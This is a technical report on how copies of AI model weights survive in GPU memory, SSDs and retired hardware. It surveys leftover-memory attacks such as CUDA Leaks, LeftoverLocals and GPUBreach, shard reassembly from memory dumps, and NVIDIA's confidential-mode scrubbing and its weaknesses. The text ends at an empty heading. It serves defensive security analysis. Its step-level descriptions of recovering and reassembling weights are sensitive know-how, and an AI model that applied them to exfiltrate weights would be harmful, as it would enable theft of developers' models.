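# Leftover AI model weights in GPU memory, storage and retired hardware

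## Where copies of a model's weights are left behind

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. To run the model, an operator copies them from a central store onto other machines. One machine may hold several copies, on its disks, in its main memory and in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation). These copies may remain after the work ends. Security engineers use the terms residual data and remanence when data stays readable after a job ends, the power is cut or the hardware changes owner.

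Leftover weights matter because anyone with a complete set needs little else to use the model. According to the US research organisation RAND (2024), they would also need computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), against a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. The architecture involves far less information than the weights and is harder to keep secret, and a thief might infer it from the weights.

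### How large a model is

A model's size is roughly its number of weights times the bytes per weight, so one trillion one-byte weights fill 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of main memory (Wang and Oswald, 2024, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*), so a model of that size needs at least 13 of them. In practice it needs more, because the GPUs must also hold working data for the text in progress and usually come eight to a server. vLLM's deployment guide *Kimi K2 Instruct*, for a trillion-parameter model with one-byte weights, gives 16 GPUs as the smallest workable group.

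Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is larger. AMD (2026) counted about 2.78 trillion parameters in 1.56 TB of files, a little over half a byte each, because most of the weights are in a four-bit format. AMD ran the model on eight of its own GPUs, with about 205 GB of weights on each. A user's deployment report on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, describes 16 NVIDIA GPUs with about 103 GB on each, and the cloud company Hyperstack used 32 H100s. Engineers call each GPU's portion a shard. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so nobody has a reason to recover it from old memory, but its measured size is a useful example because developers of closed models seldom publish theirs.

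### The path of one copy

*ServerlessLLM* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes how a server usually loads a model. The server downloads the model's files from remote storage to a solid-state drive (SSD), reads them into main memory and passes them on to the GPUs. Operators have a reason to leave copies along the way, because fetching a 130 GB model takes at least 26 seconds even over a fast network. The ServerlessLLM system deliberately keeps files on the server's drives and in its main memory for the next start. An eight-GPU server can have up to 4 TB of main memory and 64 TB of fast SSDs, enough in theory for two complete copies of Kimi K3 in memory and about forty on the drives.

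Some deployments do not need to copy the weights to a local drive. The Hugging Face user, for example, loaded Kimi K3 from a file system that the servers shared. That file system's cache was already warm, however, so some machine's memory held the data before the job began.

Training leaves copies in more places. *TierCheck* (2026) describes a way of saving checkpoints (snapshots from which training can resume after a failure) in the local machine's memory, other machines' memory and remote persistent storage. Anyone cleaning up after such a run also has to clear the machines that only held another machine's backup.

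Once the weights are loaded into GPU global memory, the GPU's large main memory, they stay there as long as the service runs. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that the usual software stores them in plaintext in large contiguous regions and never changes them. For each calculation, the GPU copies pieces of them into much smaller memories on the chip. One of these is GPU local memory, which NVIDIA calls shared memory. Each of the H100's processing units has its own first-level on-chip memory, which Wang and Oswald list as 256 kilobytes. According to nanxiao's *Memory hierarchy*, a group of GPU threads keeps its portion of local memory only while the group runs, whereas global memory lasts as long as the application.

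Main memory and both kinds of GPU memory are volatile: they need power to hold their contents. Disks and SSDs are non-volatile.

| Place | What it holds | When the job ends | When the power goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central storage | All the files | They stay, on purpose | They stay |
| Local drives | All the files, or those this server needs | They stay until someone deletes them | They stay |
| Main memory | Files or parts of files, in loading buffers and caches | The system frees the buffers; caches may remain | Contents fade |
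| GPU global memory | One shard per GPU | The driver frees it and may or may not scrub it | Contents fade |
| GPU local memory | Fragments of the latest calculation | The hardware reuses it, sometimes without clearing | Contents fade |

### Why freeing and deleting leave the data

When a program frees memory, it gives up the right to use certain addresses. Deleting a file ordinarily removes the record of where its blocks are, and the file system marks those blocks as available. Neither step changes the stored bits. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of security flaws, describes the general fault in *CWE-226* and explains that operating systems do not usually remove information on release because doing so takes time and resources. SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, likewise notes that the software that manages a program's memory generally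 leaves freed memory uncleared because of the overhead.

AMD lists its MI355X with 288 GiB of memory (about 309 GB) and a peak bandwidth of 8 TB per second, so overwriting all of it would take about 0.04 seconds at best. That overhead seems a weak reason to leave a GPU uncleared between two customers. Overwriting drives takes much longer. At the 60 GB per second that Fu and colleagues give for reading from a server's fast SSDs, a pass over 64 TB takes about 18 minutes, and writing is usually slower than reading.

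Scrubbing (overwriting memory before anyone else can use it) also fails when the programmer loses track of a copy. In MITRE's example, a program stores a secret in a buffer, asks for a larger buffer and later overwrites it. If the system moved the secret to a new address to make room, the program overwrites only the new copy and leaves the old one intact. Some old data also remains when the next user of the memory writes less than the previous user did.

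Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, looked for leftover copies of prompts in software that runs language models on personal computers. They planted a random marker in each prompt and searched the program's memory after the model had answered. Several plaintext versions of the prompts had survived from different stages of processing, and clearing routines reduced the residue but did not remove all of it. The experiment shows how a clean-up can miss copies that ordinary software makes, but it is little evidence of how much of a model's weights would survive after a job, because it tested only prompts in a running program.

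### Three moments of exposure

Residual weights are open to different people at different times, and a measure that works at one time may do nothing at another.

Software running later on the same machine may expose weights left in memory. Another customer's program may receive memory that hasn't been cleared, as in LeftoverLocals, an attack on GPU local memory published in 2024. An administrator who can read all of the machine's memory may also find the weights there. An operating system can prevent the first kind of leak by overwriting memory just before reassigning it, even if it didn't clear the memory on release, but the administrator can still read the old contents until then.

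Cutting the power erases most copies in volatile memory, though not instantly. Reading what remains requires physical access to the machine, which a technician, data centre staff or someone who has seized the server could have. A soft reboot can leave data in memory because it restarts the software while the hardware stays powered. Wang and Oswald's survey lists a 2014 experiment that read data in GPU global memory after such a reboot. MITRE includes changes between power, sleep and debug states among the points at which a device should clear its memory.

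Once hardware leaves the building for resale, repair or scrap, its drives are the main concern. A recycler, buyer or thief might have months to read them, compared with minutes for the technician. Standards for wiping media, especially NIST SP 800-88, address this stage.

The data centre's owner has physical access to all three places where weights are left behind. Jain and colleagues note that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral give up physical control of the hardware when they run their models in other firms' data centres. A developer may therefore erase everything its own software can reach and still depend on the cloud company for what happens to a failed SSD. *Picking AI's brain*, a summary of ways to steal weights by the law firm Hogan Lovells, includes both unmonitored extra copies and unauthorised physical access.

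### Four questions for every case

The cases differ a good deal in hardware and in age, so it helps to ask the same things of each:

1. How much of the model can someone recover? A few kilobytes of a calculation, one shard and a full set of files are very different losses.
2. Is the data in plaintext? A drive full of encrypted weights is useless without the key. GPUs normally hold weights in plaintext, since they read them at every step. Jain and colleagues write that this is so even in NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, while Wang and Oswald credit the H100 with memory encryption but call its details unclear.
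3. What access does the reader need? It may be an ordinary user account, administrator rights, or the hardware in hand.
4. What can an outsider check? The operator can run MITRE's test for uncleared memory, which is to write a known pattern, release the memory and try to read the pattern back. A regulator or a rival developer usually cannot.

### One shard and many

A shard from a single GPU is not enough to run the model. Much of a language model's work is multiplying a list of numbers $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. To spread this over eight GPUs, an engineer can cut $W$ into eight strips, so that GPU number $i$ holds $W_i$ and computes only its part of the result, $y_i = W_i x$. The next step needs all of $y$, so a thief with one GPU's strips cannot get beyond the first few steps, even though the shard contains part of every layer.

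AMD's arrangement for Kimi K3 works this way. The model has 896 sub-networks, called experts, and uses 16 of them for any one token. Each GPU holds a slice of every expert. The 16-GPU deployment on Hugging Face instead put 56 complete experts on each GPU. One GPU's share of the weights then has more usable structure, but it still lacks fifteen-sixteenths of the experts.

Several shards from one cluster can add up to a whole model. In AMD's setup, eight GPUs in one server together hold the entire language model, leaving out only the parts that process images. The eight shards total about 1,640 GB, more than the files themselves, because every GPU also keeps its own copy of some smaller components. The shards don't have to come from the same server. Operators run a popular model on many identical groups of GPUs, so a shard not recovered from one group also exists in all the others. If someone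 could read complete shards at random from such a fleet, with equal odds for each of the eight, they would need an average of $8 \times (1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{8})$, or about 22, to see all eight.

The thief must then put the pieces in order. Jain and colleagues did this with raw dumps of GPU global memory from a server with NVIDIA L40S GPUs. They grouped neighbouring blocks of memory into segments and tried different orderings until one reproduced a known correct output. In about eight hours they could rebuild models of up to 11 GB, which they equate to 16 layers of a Llama model. They assumed the thief already knew the architecture and had at least one correct input and output. They also dumped the memory of a running job, and leftover memory that a later program had partly overwritten would be harder to piece together. The method relied heavily on the orderly layout of the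 weights in memory. After the researchers shuffled the weights' physical placement, they could not rebuild even a 64 MB model in the same time.

Model files on a drive are easier to piece together than weights left in GPU memory, because their headers describe the contents. Kimi K3 comes as 96 files of about 16 GB each, and AMD used their headers, which describe 497,220 separate blocks of weights, to work out where every part of the model would go. So a forgotten folder on an SSD is arguably a worse leak than the same number of bytes in a GPU, even ignoring that it lasts longer.

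### Attestation and the question of who holds the weights

OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute its proprietary and unreleased weights outside the company and its partner Microsoft, according to a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Outsiders had little evidence for this beyond the company's word.

In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity, firmware and settings, and an outsider checks the signature. The statement describes the state of one device, so it cannot by itself show that no copy of the weights remains elsewhere.

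A developer might still offer a remote attestation report, because it is one of the few pieces of evidence that do not depend on the developer's word. If the weights run only inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data from the machine's operator, a valid report supports the claim that the cloud company running the server cannot directly read them. Wang and Oswald describe remote attestation as a way for distant parties to verify the *initial* state of such an environment. Leftover weights are part of its final state, so an outsider has to infer from the attested firmware and settings what the firmware does with the memory after the job ends.

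## LeftoverLocals and earlier experiments on uncleared GPU memory

GPU makers have published little about what their drivers do with memory after a program ends, so researchers have had to test it from outside. In the usual test, one program writes data that is easy to recognise and another looks for it. Since 2013, such tests have recovered leftover data from several makers' GPUs, and one recovered a small part of a language model's weights.

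### CUDA Leaks

Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) tested two NVIDIA GPUs in *CUDA Leaks*, a Tesla C2050 for servers and a cheaper GeForce GT 640. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running general calculations on its GPUs. The researchers assumed an attacker with an ordinary account who could make only the requests that any CUDA program makes. They looked for other programs' data in global memory, local memory and registers (small, very fast stores for the values a thread is working on).

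To test global memory, one program reserved four 64 KB blocks, filled two with known numbers, copied those into the other two and ended. A second program then reserved four blocks of the same size and, without writing anything, read the first program's exact numbers from the two copies. When the second program reserved a different amount of memory, it recovered only part of the data. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar experiment by another group, in which the attacking program reserved at least as much memory as the victim had used and recovered some or all of the data.

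This is the result that matters most for model weights, because a running model keeps its weights in global memory. Di Pietro and colleagues pointed out that such an attacker sees only the final state of the previous program's memory. That limit protects data that a program overwrites as it runs, but not a language model's weights, which don't change and so are all still in memory at the end. However, the test recovered only 128 KB, and a shard of a large model today is about a million times bigger.

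In the local memory test, one program wrote to local memory 50 times while another read the same memory 50 times. The GPU alternated between the two programs, and the reader recovered everything the writer had left, in the same order. This worked only while the writer was still running, because NVIDIA's software zeroed local memory before the writer exited. The reader also had little data to recover, since the Tesla had 672 KB of local memory in total and the GeForce 32 KB.

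The attack through the registers relied on the software giving a program global memory when it asks for more registers than the GPU has. On the GeForce, this route skipped the usual checks, and the attacking program could read global memory that another program was still using. Repeating the attack increased the number of leaked locations from about 32,000 after 1,000 rounds to 320,000 after 10,000. The researchers could not make the attack work on the Tesla, and on the GeForce they could not use it to change the other program's data. They suspected a bug in the driver.

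They also tested the global memory leak on a real program that encrypts web traffic on the GPU. The program repeatedly encrypted the opening of Dante's *Divine Comedy* while the attacking program searched for that text or for part of the encryption key. About 30% of attempts succeeded on the GeForce and 12% on the Tesla. The attacker had to know part of the key already to recognise it.

Di Pietro and colleagues recommended that NVIDIA's software zero global memory before giving it to another program. Zeroing took longer for larger amounts of memory. For local memory, they suggested that each program do its own clearing, which added 0.27 milliseconds on the Tesla and 1.66 milliseconds on the GeForce in their test.

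### Images left by Chrome and Adobe Reader

Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016), in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, looked for data left by ordinary desktop software. Their attacking program also ran under an account with no special rights. It first filled the GPU's memory with a repeated value, then kept checking how much memory was free. A sudden rise meant another program had just released some. The attacking program then copied out the memory, discarded the 4 KB blocks that still held the repeated value or only zeros, and joined the neighbouring blocks that remained.

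The result was a long row of bytes with no record of where a picture began or how wide it was. Each line of pixels in a picture usually resembles the next, so the data roughly repeats once per line. The researchers found the width with a Fourier transform, which picks out repeating patterns.

In a controlled test they loaded 29 photographs into GPU memory with a program that exited without clearing up, and they recovered all 29. They then turned to well-known software:

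- Google Chrome, after showing a Gmail inbox, left 113 images. They included the user's email address from the browser tab, part of the address bar and the names of senders.
- Adobe Reader left lines of readable text and pieces of figures, some from pages that were not on the screen.
- GIMP, an image editor, left nearly complete pictures after some of its filters and nothing after others.
- Matlab, a program for scientific computing, left large fragments that the researchers could put back together.

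They ran Matlab on an NVIDIA GPU and the rest on AMD, so neither company's GPUs were reliably clearing memory.

Another test closely resembled conditions on a rented server. The researchers set up two virtual machines (separate simulated computers on one physical machine) and gave each the GPU in turn. The attacker's machine filled the GPU's memory with the repeated value and shut down. The victim's machine then started, loaded the 29 photographs and shut down. When the attacker's machine started again and read the memory, it recovered 25 photographs completely and two in part. The researchers attributed the two missing photographs to the longer gap between the victim's exit and the reading. The physical computer had to stay on throughout, because a restart would have reset the GPU's memory.

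If a driver today left memory uncleared between two customers, part of a model could presumably survive in the same way. Weights would be harder to recognise than photographs, because the method depends on neighbouring lines looking alike. Zhou and colleagues did not design it for images of random pixels, and a matrix of weights looks more like random pixels than like a photograph. A thief who knew the architecture would need the method less, since they would already know the width of every matrix.

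Both experiments used GPUs with no more than 5 GB of memory and drivers that are now more than ten years old. As late as 2018, Mittal and colleagues wrote that GPU hardware and drivers did not erase GPU memory, and that users could not erase some parts themselves, such as the areas that hold program code and constants. Wang and Oswald place the problem more in the past, writing that GPUs have "historically lacked" the safeguards that make leftover memory less useful to attackers on ordinary processors. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs now have a confidential computing mode with its own clearing steps, and neither of the old experiments provides evidence about that mode.

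### The LeftoverLocals test

Newer GPUs had a similar problem in local memory. The security company Trail of Bits found the flaw, CVE-2023-4969, and made it public on 16 January 2024 in *LeftoverLocals* (2024). A paper by Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), also titled *LeftoverLocals*, gives nearly the same account, with fuller tables of the devices they tested.

The test uses two programs, a writer and a listener. The writer repeatedly fills all of the GPU's local memory with a known number, such as 123. The listener repeatedly reads local memory without writing to it first, and copies the contents into its own part of global memory, where it can check for the number. Both programs use kernels, which are short programs that run on the GPU. GPUs generally finish one kernel before they start the next, so the listener's kernel can run directly after the writer's. If the listener reliably finds 123,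 the GPU is not clearing local memory between kernels.

An attacker needs only permission to run ordinary GPU programs, and the kernel that reads the leftover data can be less than ten lines long. The victim is unlikely to notice. Reading memory before writing to it is technically an error, but according to Trail of Bits, nothing on the GPU checks for it or logs it.

Sorensen and Khlaaf say they tested 11 devices from seven vendors, but their tables list 14. Eight of the 14 leaked: three from Apple, three from AMD and two phones with Qualcomm chips. On three devices with Arm GPUs, the listener found nonzero values but never the writer's number, and Arm's engineers concluded that these values did not come from a leak. The remaining three, with GPUs from NVIDIA, Intel and Imagination, returned only zeros. Google later told the researchers that it had seen the leak on other Imagination GPUs,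 so a clean result on one device is weak evidence about the same maker's other products.

The amount that leaks depends on the size of the GPU. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large consumer card, has 84 processing units with 64 KB of local memory each, or about 5.5 MB in total. The listener could read all of it after every kernel.

### Eavesdropping on a language model

The researchers used the leak mainly to read another user's chat. The victim ran WizardLM-7B, a public model with about seven billion weights, on the AMD card. The model ran in llama.cpp, a common program for running language models on one's own computer. Sorensen and Khlaaf replaced one llama.cpp routine, which multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers, because they considered it poorly optimised. Their more typical version keeps the whole list in local memory.

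In the first stage of the attack, the listener collects enough fragments of weights to tell which public model the victim is running, and the attacker downloads that model. In the second, the listener waits for the last step of the calculation, in which the model multiplies its final list of numbers by a matrix of weights to choose the next token. The matrix is about 128 MB, far more than local memory can hold, but the list is only about 4 KB, so the listener can read all of it. The listener could nearly always recognise the list as 4 KB of numbers with zeros on either side.

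The attacker can repeat the multiplication using the list from the victim's GPU and the matrix from the downloaded model, and get the same token. The recovered text closely matched the victim's. Some words appeared twice or were missing because the listener's kernel ran at the wrong moment, and some came out as a related word, such as another company's name.

### How much of the model leaked

The figure that Trail of Bits gives for a single query, 181 MB, comes from counting what is in local memory after each of the model's 33 layers:

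$$5.5\ \text{MB} \times 33 \approx 181\ \text{MB}$$

Much of the data the listener gets is about the conversation. The researchers estimate that the listener gets about 2.5 MB of weights and 2.5 MB of inputs for each layer. Over 33 layers, the weights total about 80 MB.

They do not give the size of the model file, but its name shows that it stores weights in a format of about five bits each. Seven billion such weights need about 4.4 GB, so the share that leaked is

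$$\frac{80\ \text{MB}}{7 \times 10^9 \times \tfrac{5}{8}\ \text{bytes}} \approx 1.8\%$$

The true share may be lower, because software often unpacks compressed weights into a larger format before multiplying them. Sorensen and Khlaaf describe many layers as having weights and inputs of hundreds of megabytes, which is more than one would expect from the size of the compressed file. If each weight took four bytes in local memory, 80 MB would hold 20 million of them, or about 0.3% of the model.

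Even 0.3% should be plenty to identify a public model, because the attacker only has to find a file that contains the same numbers. The researchers assumed this matching would be straightforward and did not report testing it. They also stated that the fragments are not enough to rebuild the calculation. The attacker instead downloads the complete model from Hugging Face.

This step fails for a secret model because the fragments match nothing that the attacker can download, so 98% or more of the weights stay missing. The eavesdropping fails too, because the attacker can steal the final list of numbers but has no copy of the 128 MB matrix to multiply it by. A private model fine-tuned from a public one might be an exception if enough of its weights stayed close to the original for the attacker to recognise it, but even then the attacker could download only the public version.

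### Would listening for longer recover more?

Since one query leaves so little, how much an attacker could recover could depend heavily on whether later queries leave different weights. Sorensen and Khlaaf do not report testing this. If every query left a new 80 MB, 55 queries would cover the whole 4.4 GB. If each query left one of 55 equal portions at random, the attacker would need about 250 queries to see them all, a number that a busy service handles very quickly.

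The listener would probably recover much less. To multiply large matrices, the software cuts them into small tiles and passes these through local memory a few at a time. The listener can't interrupt a kernel halfway, so it can read only the tiles left in local memory when the kernel ends. If the GPU processes the tiles in the same order every time, each query leaves the same ones behind, and the listener can't recover the rest, however long it runs. In the CUDA Leaks tests, the NVIDIA GPUs assigned work to their processing units in a fixed order, at least at the start of each kernel.

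But the order might vary in practice. Prompts of different lengths produce matrices of different sizes, and the software may divide these differently. CUDA Leaks also describes an attack through the registers in which repetition helped, although that attack relied on a bug in how NVIDIA's software assigned global memory and did not involve tiles. Someone with a vulnerable AMD card could settle the question by running a few thousand varied prompts and counting how many distinct weights appeared. The attacker would still have to work out where each tile belonged.

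A second practical limit is that the attacker has to share the GPU with the victim while the model is running. Trail of Bits saw the leak on Linux servers with several users, including between Docker containers, which are meant to keep programs separate. The company thought large cloud providers were unlikely to let customers share a GPU this way, though it had no conclusive evidence. A model that needs eight or sixteen whole GPUs also leaves little room for another customer's program. For a frontier developer, the more realistic threat is probably an intruder who has taken over another program on its own servers.

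### Fixes, vendor by vendor

The best fix is for the GPU to clear local memory between kernels, as NVIDIA's and Intel's GPUs already appeared to do. The clearing must happen in the same uninterrupted step as the calculation. Mesa, an open-source driver for AMD GPUs, cleared local memory after a kernel, but it used a separate kernel to do so, and a listener's kernel could run between the two.

Users can also protect themselves by ending each kernel with instructions that overwrite local memory. Trail of Bits warns that the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, may remove these instructions because nothing later uses the result. Most users also rely on kernels from large libraries, which they could not easily change.

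AMD's status below comes from its security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised on 18 July 2025. The other vendors' statuses come from Sorensen and Khlaaf and are as of 1 February 2024.

| Vendor | Status |
|---|---|
| Apple | The A17 and M3 chips include a fix. An iPad Air with the A12 chip appeared to have a patch, but a MacBook Air with the M2 still leaked. |
| Qualcomm | A firmware update, version 2.07, fixes some devices. Others may still leak. |
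| Imagination | The company released a fix in December 2023. |
| AMD | An administrator can switch on a protective mode. It is off by default. |
| NVIDIA and Arm | Both companies told the researchers that their devices did not leak. |
| Intel | The company did not reply. The researchers' tests found only zeros. |

AMD matters most because it is the only vendor with a confirmed leak that also sells GPUs for running large models in data centres. Its protective mode stops different processes (running programs) from using the GPU at the same time and clears registers between them. AMD expects this to slow down machines where several processes would otherwise share the GPU, which is presumably why administrators have to turn it on.

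AMD released a driver update to isolate virtual machines on one server from each other for the MI300X in May 2024. The equivalent for the older MI210, a driver update and a firmware update, came on 9 June 2025, almost 17 months after the disclosure. To isolate programs that run directly on one machine, or inside one virtual machine, an administrator needs ROCm, AMD's software for GPU computing, in version 6.2.4 on the MI300X and MI300A and version 6.3.1 on the MI210 and MI250. For the MI25 and three Radeon PRO cards, the bulletin only tells customers to contact AMD, and it does not list the newer MI355X.

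On 5 June 2025, AMD released the Windows driver with the fix for the consumer RX 7000 series, which includes the card used in the chat demonstration. AMD's July 2025 revision still listed October 2025 as the target for Windows drivers for several older consumer series.

Because the mode is off by default, an outsider checking whether a server is protected would need evidence that the mode is on, as well as that the driver is up to date. A customer who rents a whole machine can get some evidence of the setting by running the writer and the listener, whose code Trail of Bits published. The test would show only how the machine behaved at the time, since an administrator could change the setting afterwards.

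### Work from 2025 and 2026

A brief search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no published recovery of a complete large model from data left in GPU global memory, registers or caches. The closest results come from programs that were still running.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used an attack called Rowhammer to read other programs' data from GPU global memory. Repeatedly accessing the same rows of a memory chip can make electrical charge leak from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. The researchers targeted the GPU's page tables, which record what physical memory each program may use. They first placed one of the attacking program's own page tables in a row they knew was prone to bit flips. A flipped bit then pointed the program at another page table, which it could rewrite to give itself access to all GPU memory. The researchers used this access to take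 secret encryption keys and weights of a language model.

Clearing memory after use would not have prevented this, because the victim still needed the data. An attacker with the same access could also read memory that another program had released but the driver had not yet cleared, so the attack makes any delay in clearing more dangerous.

Lin and colleagues demonstrated Rowhammer on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with error correction off. They found two cloud companies that rented out such GPUs with error correction off by default. But the largest models usually run on server GPUs with HBM, and the researchers wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on that memory.

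Jain and colleagues also rebuilt models from the memory of a running job, so their work does not show whether a usable copy remains after the job ends.

Ibrahim and colleagues studied leftover data in a computer's main memory. They repeated their search for old prompts with part of the model running on an NVIDIA GPU, to see whether this would keep the prompts out of main memory. After one request, they found nine copies of their planted markers in main memory, and after two more requests they found all sixteen. Moving work to the GPU did not remove the copies that the software had made on the way.

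A full-scale version of the 2013 global memory test would provide the most evidence about leftover weights. An operator would load a known model onto a current data-centre GPU, end the job and hand the GPU to a program under another account. That program would reserve all of the memory, read it without writing anything and compare the contents with the model's files. Cloud companies have everything they need to do this. A customer would find it much harder because it would have to give the GPU back and then rent the same one again.

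## NVIDIA's confidential computing mode: what it clears and what its attestation report shows

The H100 was NVIDIA's first GPU with a full confidential computing mode, which aims to keep a customer's code and data from whoever runs the server. The customer works inside a confidential virtual machine. The server's main processor encrypts this machine's memory and isolates it from all other software. The GPU mode extends this protected area to the GPU and lets the customer check the GPU with an attestation report before sending it anything.

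NVIDIA publishes the source code of part of its driver, the software through which an operating system controls the GPU. It publishes much less about the firmware that runs on the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how the mode works on the H100. They modified the open parts of the driver to record what it sent to the GPU, then compared the records with NVIDIA's papers and patents. This let them observe the driver's clearing commands directly, but they had to infer most of what happens inside the GPU.

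### How the driver clears freed memory

In ordinary mode, the driver clears a region of memory by commanding a copy engine to overwrite it. A copy engine is a part of the GPU that moves data between memories. Clearing memory this way can protect a customer from the next customer but not from the host, meaning the server's operating system and its administrators. According to Gu and colleagues, a host administrator can freely read and change the GPU's memory in this mode.

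In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks the host from the *compute protected region*, which takes up most of the GPU's memory and holds the weights. But the driver's commands still pass through an area of main memory that the host can read and change. The driver therefore sends its clearing commands to SEC2, a small security processor in the GPU that can check signatures:

1. The driver's memory manager frees some of the GPU's memory, which triggers the scrub.
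2. It splits a large region into smaller chunks and writes a command to fill each chunk with zeros.
3. It signs the commands with a secret key that it shares with SEC2, and places them where the GPU can fetch them.
4. SEC2 checks each signature and zeroes the chunk. It then signals the driver, which can reuse the space that held the signature.
5. After the last chunk, the GPU flushes its caches, which may hold copies of recent data, and signals that the whole region is clear.

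Without signatures, someone who controls the host could change the address in a command. The GPU would then zero an empty region and leave the weights in memory.

The researchers found two weaknesses. The driver signs the commands but does not encrypt them, so the host can see what the driver is clearing and when. The completion signals are unprotected because SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so an attacker on the host could forge one.

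A signature also doesn't prove that a command arrived, only that nobody altered it. An attacker might hold back the commands and forge the completion signal, so that the driver treats uncleared memory as clear. Gu and colleagues warn about tampering with the signals but do not report carrying out such an attack. The effect would probably be limited, because the firewall would still keep the host out of the uncleared memory. That memory would most likely go to another program in the same customer's virtual machine, which could still matter to a developer who runs untrusted code beside a secret model.

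Earlier versions of NVIDIA's driver signed clearing commands with a key that the driver also used for other work, while recent versions have two keys just for these commands. One of the two is for encryption and was unused when the researchers looked, so they suspect that NVIDIA plans to encrypt the commands later.

### Resets, mode changes and crashes

When the GPU resets, its firmware clears more than the driver's scrub of freed memory does. According to NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), switching the confidential mode on or off takes effect only after a reset. During the reset, the GPU locks its memory until the firmware has scrubbed it. The firmware also clears the registers and the small on-chip memories, which the driver's scrub does not cover.

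The reset makes it hard for a dishonest host to reach weights that a customer has left behind:

- If the host switches the confidential mode off to get past the firewall, the change requires a reset, which scrubs the memory.
- If the host gives the GPU to a virtual machine of its own, that machine needs a new encrypted session with the GPU. The GPU will not start one without a reset.
- If the host tries to load firmware that skips the scrub, the GPU will reject it, because it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

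The white paper does not cover crashes separately, but the likely results follow from these rules. If a single program crashes, the virtual machine's operating system should reclaim its resources, and the driver should free and scrub its GPU memory as usual. If the whole virtual machine crashes, no driver is left to send the scrub commands, so the weights presumably stay in GPU memory, in plaintext, until someone resets the GPU.

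If an operator spread Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights evenly over 32 H100s, as in Hyperstack's deployment, each GPU would hold about 49 GB, and a crash on one eight-GPU server would leave a quarter of the model in GPU memory. The firewall should keep the host's software from reading them, and the next session would begin with a memory scrub. But the server might wait days for a repair, and until then the weights' protection would depend on the firewall and the building's physical security.

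| Event | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A program frees memory | The driver can scrub it with a copy engine | The driver orders SEC2 to zero it |
| A program ends or crashes | Depends on when the driver scrubs, which the white paper does not cover | The driver should free the memory and have SEC2 zero it |
| The virtual machine shuts down or crashes | Depends on the cloud company's procedures | The encryption keys are lost, and the GPU must reset and scrub before a new session |
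| Someone changes the mode | The GPU resets and scrubs | The GPU resets and scrubs |
| A new customer gets the GPU | Depends on the cloud company's procedures | The GPU must reset and scrub before the new customer's session |

Resets may be rare while one customer keeps the GPU. NVIDIA's driver normally shuts down the GPU's state when no program is using it, and in confidential mode this would destroy the session's keys and force a reset. Nertney therefore tells developers to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded. Clearing between two jobs in the same virtual machine then depends on the driver's own scrub.

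NVIDIA published the white paper in July 2023, when the mode was in early access, and warned that early releases might not support everything the paper described. NVIDIA has since made the mode generally available. Gu and colleagues' account of resets agrees with the white paper's, but they based it largely on NVIDIA's patents. They did not test a reset by writing a pattern to GPU memory beforehand and checking whether it remained.

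### How long it takes to overwrite 80 GB

The version of the H100 used in eight-GPU servers has a peak memory bandwidth of about 3.35 TB per second. Overwriting all of its memory once at that speed would take

$$\frac{80\ \text{GB}}{3{,}350\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 0.024\ \text{seconds}$$

Eight GPUs can do this at the same time, so a whole server takes no longer than one GPU. The real time must be longer than the peak-speed estimate, since SEC2 checks a signature for every chunk and may not write at full speed. Gu and colleagues give no timings, but at one hundredth of the peak speed the job would still take only 2.4 seconds.

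Loading the weights takes much longer than clearing the GPU. Nertney says data moves from the main processor to the GPU at about 4 GB per second in confidential mode, because the processor has to encrypt everything first. At that rate, filling an 80 GB GPU takes about 20 seconds, so clearing it between customers would add little to the time needed to start a model.

### Whether GPU memory holds ciphertext

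Nertney states that the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is unencrypted, even in confidential mode. A missed scrub therefore matters more than it would if the memory were encrypted, because encrypted leftover weights would be useless once the key was gone. NVIDIA considers this memory safe from common physical attack tools because it sits in the same package as the GPU chip. The GPU encrypts data that leaves the package and decrypts data that enters.

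This supports Jain and colleagues, who wrote that weights stay in plaintext in GPU memory, and contradicts Wang and Oswald, who wrote that the H100 encrypts its memory. Some sellers make the same mistake. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, tells customers that the H100 and newer GPUs encrypt every write to HBM when the mode is on, but NVIDIA's account of its own hardware is better evidence. A customer who believed Spheron might see no need to ask whether anyone clears the memory.

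For the H100's successors, public descriptions deal mostly with data in transit:

- *Blackwell.* In its release notes for the B200, NVIDIA describes a mode that gives one GPU to each confidential virtual machine and passes encrypted data through a shared buffer, as on the H100. That says nothing about how the B200 stores the data afterwards.
- *Rubin.* NVIDIA calls this generation's main system, which fills a whole rack, its first rack-scale trusted execution environment. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. A bus is a connection between components, and encrypting a connection does not by itself mean that the data stays encrypted in memory.

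Until NVIDIA states otherwise for a particular product, it seems safest to assume that weights in GPU memory are in plaintext and that someone has to clear them.

### What cloud customers can find out

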